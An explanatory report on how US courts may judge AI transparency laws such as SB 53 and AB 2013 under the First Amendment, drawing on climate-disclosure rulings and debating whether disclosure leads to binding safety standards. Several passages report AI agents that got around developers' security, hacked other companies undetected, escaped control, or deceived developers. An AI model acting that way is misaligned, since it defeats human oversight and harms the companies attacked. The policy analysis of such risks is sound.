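The outcome of a case can depend on which of three tests the judges apply. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes all three.

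| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The law can survive |
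| *Zauderer*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law mostly survives |

A state could probably make Tillman, the hypothetical dishwasher maker in Ohio, print each machine's yearly electricity use on a label, but it would have far more trouble making the company publish its opinion on whether households should own fewer appliances.

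Most reporting laws fall between these two examples, and courts have been moving the boundaries. The core of commercial speech is an offer to sell something, and a report to a regulator makes no such offer. Judges also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later let a city make shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, on the grounds that scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about catastrophic AI risk.

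### Two rulings on reports to the state

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 matter most for AI. The first concerned a California law on the design of websites that children use. The law required companies to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, and to give the state those assessments on request. California argued that confidential reports aren't compelled speech. According to Business2Community, the court rejected this argument and found that the law made businesses "opine on potential harm to children". *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the ruling casts doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including laws on AI.

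The second decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (reproduced by FindLaw), came three weeks later. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and what they did about such posts. The state called this a transparency measure about a product, but the judges said the reports would reveal a company's opinions on politically fraught subjects. They applied strict scrutiny, which those parts of the law failed.

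California also pointed out that companies only had to report policies they already had. The court said this didn't make the reports commercial speech. It accepted that an existing policy might be commercial speech, but distinguished the policy from a company's opinions about it and reasons for it. That distinction could matter a good deal for safety frameworks.

### What the court decided about climate reporting

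In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged California's two climate laws, SB 253 on emissions and SB 261 on climate-related financial risk. They argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened trade between states. A district judge refused to block either law in August 2025. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision, on the speech claim alone.

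The court upheld the refusal to block Scope 1 and 2 reporting. These figures are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors and lenders. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges comparing emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". Tillman doesn't have to say that its emissions are wrong or that it supports California's climate policy. The court therefore treated the required disclosures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test would also fit.

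California justified the duty as a way to give investors accurate data, reduce emissions, and prevent misleading speech. The court accepted the first two reasons but rejected the third because, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

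The judges credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting, and this evidence helped save the disclosure law. The main UK and US studies report effects of that size, but some of the cuts faded or were offset by increases at exempt plants. The Chamber can point this out when the district court considers the full evidence.

The Scope 3 requirement failed because it covers other people's emissions. Tillman would have to report emissions from the steelworks that supply it and from the power stations that run its customers' dishwashers. The court found this too far removed from Tillman's own operations to count as commercial speech, and applied strict scrutiny. Tillman would have to collect the data from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement.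 California had also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. A 2026 conference paper by Tan, Luo and Su finds such an effect, so the state may have evidence to offer at trial.

The choice of test affected the outcome. The business groups argued that California could estimate companies' emissions itself instead of making them report. The court rejected this argument for Scopes 1 and 2, but for Scope 3, where the state had to meet a harder test, it accepted state estimates as a less restrictive alternative.

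All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. To report its climate-related risks, a company has to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and explain how climate change should influence its plans. The court said this compels companies to make value-laden judgments on a contested political subject. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the court suggested alternatives such as publicising existing disclosures or offering companies incentives. Morrison Foerster adds that the state could regulate emissions directly.

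SB 261 took its content from the TCFD's recommendations, so the ruling affects companies' descriptions of their own future, which the TCFD considered the most useful part of climate reporting for investors. The SEC has long required listed companies to describe what might go wrong, and Anthropic's description took up 93 pages. Those predictions accompany an offer to sell shares, so they are probably much easier to defend as commercial speech than a report that a private company must post on its website.

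### A preliminary ruling

The court decided only which claims were likely to succeed, which determines the duties California can enforce while the case continues. Both sides can now bring more evidence to the district court, and the Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions.

The district court also has to decide whether SB 253 is severable, meaning whether the rest of the law can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could fall too, even though the appeals court found them likely constitutional. California courts normally keep the valid part of a law that contains a severability clause, according to *X Corp.*

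Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked both laws. He had also sat on both 2024 panels (Smith, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2024; The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). A split panel makes further review more likely. The deadline to request a rehearing by a larger group of judges fell around 23 November. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), last updated early that day, lists no petition. Either side could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

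### How SB 53 might fare under the same reasoning

No court has ruled on a speech challenge to SB 53, so how *Sanchez* would apply to it is uncertain. Five months before the *Sanchez* ruling, Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI named SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that could face a speech challenge. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to tie disclosures to a product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Only some of SB 53's duties follow this advice.

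**Facts about a company's own practices.** Quill, the invented AI developer, must publish its model's intended uses, say how far outside evaluators were involved and describe its safeguards. If it writes that no single employee can copy the model's weights, it is stating a fact about its own operations, much like Tillman's gas consumption. California could add that these facts help customers choose a model. The state's case is strongest for these duties, and they would probably survive.

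The framework as a whole is harder to classify because it contains opinions as well as facts. A challenger could cite *X Corp.* and argue that a threshold for unacceptable danger is an opinion, even if Quill wrote it before the law existed. California would answer that SB 53 lets Quill choose its own thresholds, and that the security of model weights is not politically contested the way hate speech is.

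California would have more trouble defending the duty to justify a material change, because the court distinguished a company's reasons for its policies from the policies themselves. If only that duty were struck down, Quill could delete its secure-storage condition and publish the new text without explaining why.

SB 53 looks more like SB 261 in requiring large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A challenger would say that Quill must make predictions about a disputed danger, using the state's definition. Many of the scenarios also depend on outsiders' actions. Quill can't control whether a terrorist uses its model to make a weapon, just as Tillman can't control a steelworks' emissions.

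California's best reply is that much of an assessment consists of observations about a product, such as "The model broke into the test network in four attempts out of ten," rather than predictions, such as "The chance of a catastrophe is below 1%." The law also requires Quill to explain how it assesses and limits the risk, not what society should do about AI. A judge might accept this argument for test results but still object to making Quill disclose the conclusions it draws from them.

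If strict scrutiny applied, California would have a stronger interest than it had in *Sanchez*, because preventing mass deaths is more pressing than informing investors. It also couldn't easily replace the disclosures with its own estimates, because outsiders can't test a model they have no access to. But a challenger could suggest that California instead pay for voluntary testing or regulate dangerous models directly. The challenger could cite the legislature's finding that publishing a framework was already industry best practice, although the legislature also found that reporting was uneven.

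The lack of evidence may be a bigger problem. The court upheld Scope 1 and 2 reporting partly because of measured reductions in emissions, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety. Intermediate scrutiny also requires a law to directly advance its purpose, so a good study of what developers did before and after SB 53 would make even the factual duties easier to defend.

**Confidential reports to the state.** The ruling on children's websites rejected the argument that a report raises no speech problem if the public never sees it. California would do better to defend the reports on their content. An incident report records what happened and when, and governments have long required such reports after workplace and aviation accidents. The clause on models that deceive their developers is harder to defend this way, because Quill has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially increased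 catastrophic risk. The summaries of risk from internal use are even more vulnerable to challenge, because they contain the same kind of predictions as the published assessments, and confidentiality probably wouldn't protect them.

SB 53's ban on false statements and its requirement that companies follow their own frameworks are less vulnerable, because they mainly concern deception and conduct. But if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, companies would no longer have to write one that they could be held to. Much of the law could then become unenforceable, even if no judge objected to the rest.

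A court challenge needs only one plaintiff. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so neither seems likely to sue, but a competitor or a business association still could.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI has already challenged another AI transparency law, California's AB 2013. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It lists twelve topics for the summary, such as where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

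Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. In his opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare the models on the market. For example, a user with a medical question may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that the law's real aim was to influence its models' output by exposing supposed bias in the data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this and noted that the language about bias came from a labour federation that backed the bill.

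The victory was narrow. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had presented more evidence, for example if it showed that high-level summaries were of little use to consumers.

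xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient test. A broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, thinks the courts will probably side with the state. But he warns that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws switching on and off unpredictably, and Transformer notes that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing.

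*Sanchez* probably helps California. Ninth Circuit panels normally have to follow the court's earlier published rulings, and the data a developer trained on are a fact about its own past conduct, just as a company's emissions are. The precedent doesn't fit perfectly, because the court in *Sanchez* relied on the needs of investors and AB 2013 is meant for consumers. In *X Corp.*, the court also warned that a disclosure doesn't become commercial speech merely because it might affect someone's choice of product. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there would consider it.

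xAI has a second constitutional claim, that publishing trade secrets destroys its property without compensation. This argument threatens SB 53 less. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published very general AB 2013 summaries. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will find it hard to show that complying would reveal anything valuable.

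### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect pressure. Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. He asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

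The Justice Department's first target was Colorado's AI act. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI sued Colorado over the act on 9 April 2026. By May the department was challenging it too, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The act mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, not frontier safety, so a ruling on it might have little bearing on safety frameworks.

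The order names two other grounds for lawsuits, and both look fairly weak against SB 53. One is that a state law conflicts with existing federal rules, but there is no federal safety law for frontier models. The other is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. SB 53 is probably easier to defend, because several of the developers it covers are based in California. The best argument against it is therefore the speech claim, which developers can already make themselves.

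Congress could do much more. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute would probably all fit that description. General consumer-protection laws probably would not, so the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about its escaped agents could still use theirs.

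Neither the draft bill nor the executive order preempts any state law. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since they now face three incident-reporting regimes with two different deadlines. A federal duty would also reach companies in all fifty states without depending on California's regulators. But the climate record shows the danger of giving up state laws in return. When the SEC stopped defending its disclosure rule, California still had laws requiring some of the same information. Under the House draft, if a federal agency neglected its duties on AI, the states could not step in until the three years were over.

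The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a developer could challenge the federal disclosure duty with the same arguments about predictions and contested judgments. If the challenge succeeded, courts would have to decide whether the bar on state laws could stand without the disclosure duty. If they kept the bar, no government in the United States could enforce a frontier AI disclosure law until it expired.

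## Is disclosure a step towards binding safety standards, or a substitute for them?

SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it don't set a minimum level of safety. People who want one disagree about whether these laws bring it closer.

One view is that disclosure makes binding standards easier to set. Before legislators can set a limit, they need to know what to measure, what companies already do and what is achievable. Suppose eight developers had to report how quickly they can shut down a misbehaving model, and six could do it within ten minutes while two needed a day. A legislator who wanted a 30-minute limit could use those reports to show that it was practical. The state would also have staff who had read the reports, and there would already be an agreed definition of "shut down".

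The opposing view is that disclosure takes the place of binding standards. Legislators have limited time and political capital, and once they have passed a disclosure law they can say they have dealt with the problem. A company that fears strict rules therefore has a reason to support a disclosure law. Disclosure also makes companies' own practices the benchmark, so if all eight developers needed a day to shut down a model, a day would start to look like best practice.

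The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a general version of this argument in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They think lawmakers choose disclosure because it looks cheap and meets little opposition, and that it can crowd out more useful regulation. There is some experimental evidence of crowding out in climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on support for a carbon tax. Support fell when people could also choose a mild policy that signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The effect went away when people learned how little the mild policy would achieve.

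This evidence is indirect because it concerns switching households to green electricity, not requiring companies to publish reports. If an adequate carbon price was politically out of reach, as Armour and colleagues thought, disclosure didn't displace it.

### Emissions data and carbon prices

In California's climate policy, reporting led to a binding rule. In 2006 the legislature passed AB 32, which required the state to cut its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020 and the California Air Resources Board to make large emitters report theirs. Factories and power plants first reported in 2009. The board therefore had several years of data from these sites by 2013, when the state began to cap their emissions and make them hold a permit for each tonne.

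The EU, by contrast, opened its carbon market in 2005 before it had verified emissions figures for most sites, so governments relied heavily on estimates. If a country's factories emit 100 million tonnes a year but the estimate is 106 million, a government that wants a 3% cut issues permits for about 103 million tonnes, and nobody has to cut anything. The first verified figures, published in 2006, showed that companies had received more permits than they needed. The permit price roughly halved within days and was close to zero by 2007.

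The EU's experience supports the case for collecting data first. But California's factories reported under a law that already set a binding target, so everyone knew what the data were for. The corporate reports that grew out of the TCFD's recommendations had no such purpose, and they have not led to a comparable limit. The EU came closest with a separate 2024 directive that would have required large companies to adopt and carry out climate transition plans, but it dropped that requirement in the same 2026 package that cut back the CSRD.

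A government can also undo a binding rule built on good data. In 2022 Congress created a charge on methane from oil and gas sites, based on the emissions they reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2025, before any company had paid, Congress postponed the charge until 2034. The agency now proposes to suspend oil and gas reporting until the same year.

### The missing minimum in SB 53

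The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that SB 53 lets a large company announce, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Even if a developer finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law itself doesn't require it to reduce that risk. ARI was mainly warning Congress not to copy SB 53, because California can amend its laws fairly easily while a federal law might stay unchanged for years. ARI still sees some use in disclosure, since it wants federal agencies to be able to turn the best practices in companies' own commitments into minimum requirements.

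Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale and never gives it the top rating. It rates the law's alignment as "partial" on three principles, "vague" on five, including safety, and "absent" on two. The ratings are a little harsh, because the two principles rated "absent" concern training data and the explainability of models, which SB 53 was never meant to regulate.

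According to the Stanford analysis, SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles, but California's political process had already rejected it. This weakens the claim that SB 53 took the place of a stricter law. However, Governor Newsom might have found SB 1047 harder to veto without a milder law as an alternative.

Defenders of a disclosure-only law can reply that a standard set too early would write poor practice into law. Suppose that in 2024 California had required extra safeguards for any model that could answer a certain list of biology questions. Anthropic's newer models pass most of the company's quick tests of this kind, so the list would now hardly distinguish a dangerous model from a knowledgeable one. Developers would still have to run the test, and some would do nothing more because they had met the legal requirement.

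This is a good argument against writing a particular test or score into law. It is much weaker against requiring companies to isolate a model during hacking tests, to be able to shut it down, or to let outsiders check their claims. A legislature can require those things without knowing exactly which capabilities are dangerous. In a passage quoted by ARI, Bommasani and colleagues, whose advice led to SB 53, wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, citing the tobacco industry's record of distorting the evidence on smoking.

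### What California did after the 2026 incidents

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect. In the text published by the State of California, he cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that got around their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also notes that some company leaders had invited stricter regulation.

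Besides speeding up the state's work on auditors, the order asked the Government Operations Agency to advise by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs;
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers produce;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing regularly that it works;
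- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases.

The order gave developers no new duties. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one.

The agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, go beyond those four questions. According to the Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to them. The state would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

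Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The article also lists narrower proposals that address known weaknesses in SB 53. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

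The proposals on auditors may matter most. The state would license auditors, and it should consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about losing a client.

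None of this is law, and Newsom can't enact the recommendations himself. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That promise doesn't include the baseline standards or the cap on self-improvement.

The industry's response has been mixed. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who had co-led the 2025 California report, said the company was encouraged that the recommendations moved the discussion forward on independent evaluation. In October, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found investors and founders at a San Francisco technology event delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Some disagreement within the industry is unsurprising, since a large developer that already pays for outside tests would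 lose less from a testing requirement than a start-up would.

### The bills for 2027

Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December 2026, and the session starts in earnest on 4 January. The main bill on safety standards is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the state's new law on AI auditors. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 rather than add a separate law. The table compares the law in force with the two sets of proposals. The details of AB 1 come from Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), except the computing threshold, which is from Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

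| | SB 53 (law) | November recommendations (not law) | AB 1 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how safe is safe enough | The developer | The state, through baseline standards | The bill adds substantive requirements to the disclosure duties |
| Outside evaluation | None required | Compulsory at every stage | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
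| Emergency powers | None | Shutdown orders | Emergency orders from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office |
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | Not specified in the summary | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Not specified in the summary | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

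Developers below SB 53's revenue threshold escape its fines. The provision in the last row would close that gap. If Quill, the invented AI developer, spent $150 million a year on frontier research, it would count as a large developer under AB 1 regardless of its revenue, and would have an evaluator in its offices.

In the earlier example, Quill deleted a storage safeguard a week before a release. With that evaluator in place, someone outside the company would have known about the deletion before the model went on sale. Whether Quill could still have released the model would depend on the minimum requirements in the final law, because an evaluator who can only observe still provides only a form of disclosure.

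SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* says developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety research and developing more capable models, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Cal OES could then limit how much computing power companies use for self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter.

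This is closer to the design of AB 32 than SB 53 is, because the reports would feed directly into a limit. The limit may be hard to get right. Suppose Quill uses 40 of its 100 units of computing power to automate AI research, and the state caps that share at 25%. If Quill then doubles its total to 200 units, it can comply and still use 50 units for this research, more than before. Mowshowitz says the bill might also impose absolute limits on how fast capabilities advance, which would address this problem but require a reliable way to measure capabilities.

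Mowshowitz endorses both bills. A year earlier he would not have supported anything like SB 27, because he feared the state would implement it badly, but he now thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away and that waiting is riskier. He also collects reactions from people at the labs. One OpenAI employee supports both bills, while another likes AB 1 but worries about caps on shares of computing power. These are personal opinions, and the labs may take a different position once the bills reach a committee.

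Other proposals include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, part of a package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI bills, one of which would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control.

### Did SB 53 help?

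SB 53 has done some of what a first step towards binding standards should do. Bauer-Kahan could amend an existing statute, with definitions that developers already use, and give new powers to an office that already receives their reports. Legislators also learned from the law's failures. They found out exactly which definition to change when a Cal OES official told them that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold.

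But SB 53 supplied little of the evidence for stricter rules, and the case for them owes more to the recent loss-of-control incidents. Bauer-Kahan says that much of what the public knows about those incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that it is unclear whether any of the incidents met SB 53's threshold. If OpenAI and others had kept quiet, the law might not have revealed the problem that legislators now want to solve.

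California has so far given little support to the view that disclosure is a substitute for binding standards, since legislators returned to the subject after passing SB 53. New York may give it more. The version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and ARI praised it for those provisions. The final text follows California's disclosure model instead, so a disclosure law seems to have given politicians a milder option when a stricter one was within reach.

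### Why climate and AI rules are moving in opposite directions

The EU narrowed its climate reporting law a little over three years after adopting it, while California is considering much stricter AI rules after a single year. The number of companies covered is probably part of the reason. The CSRD originally covered about 49,000 companies, and at the Commission's predicted cost of €129,000 each, the total would have been roughly €6 billion. If ten AI developers each paid €20 million a year for outside evaluators, the total would be €200 million a year, and small suppliers would not have to answer questionnaires. This may also be why the EU postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which affect many ordinary businesses, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

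Having few companies can also help an industry resist regulation, because a handful of rich companies can organise opposition more easily than 49,000 manufacturers. A cap on research could cost a leading developer far more than any report. Much less money was at stake in SB 53, yet Winshell attributed its weakening to industry lobbying. The low total cost of AI disclosure duties may explain why they have survived, but not why legislators now want to go beyond them.

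Visible incidents explain that better. The attack on Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a company responsible for it. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its failure to secure and monitor the models. Emissions from Norrby, the invented washing machine maker, add slightly to the risk of floods everywhere, but nobody can attribute a particular flood to them. But laws passed after a scandal may lose support as people forget it. Congress passed strict accounting rules in 2002, within a year of the collapse of the energy company Enron, and in 2010 it permanently exempted smaller listed companies from one of the most expensive requirements.

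Electoral politics matters too. Many people expect Newsom to run for president, and he contrasts his AI plan with President Trump's approach, which he says leaves regulation to the companies. Irene Liu, who runs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Focal News that California feels the need to act because the developers are based there and the federal government is doing nothing.

California has also been stricter than Washington on climate. Its legislature refused a two-year delay to its two climate disclosure laws, though a court blocked much of them. Part of the contrast is therefore between governments rather than between climate and AI. A fairer test would compare climate and AI within one jurisdiction, and California's legislators have so far defended disclosure in both.

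The comparison also sets enacted laws against pending bills. AB 1 and SB 27 could shrink before they pass, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act did, or Congress could override them, as the House draft probably would. AB 1 is at the stage the CSRD had reached in 2021, when the Commission had proposed it but no company had yet paid to comply.
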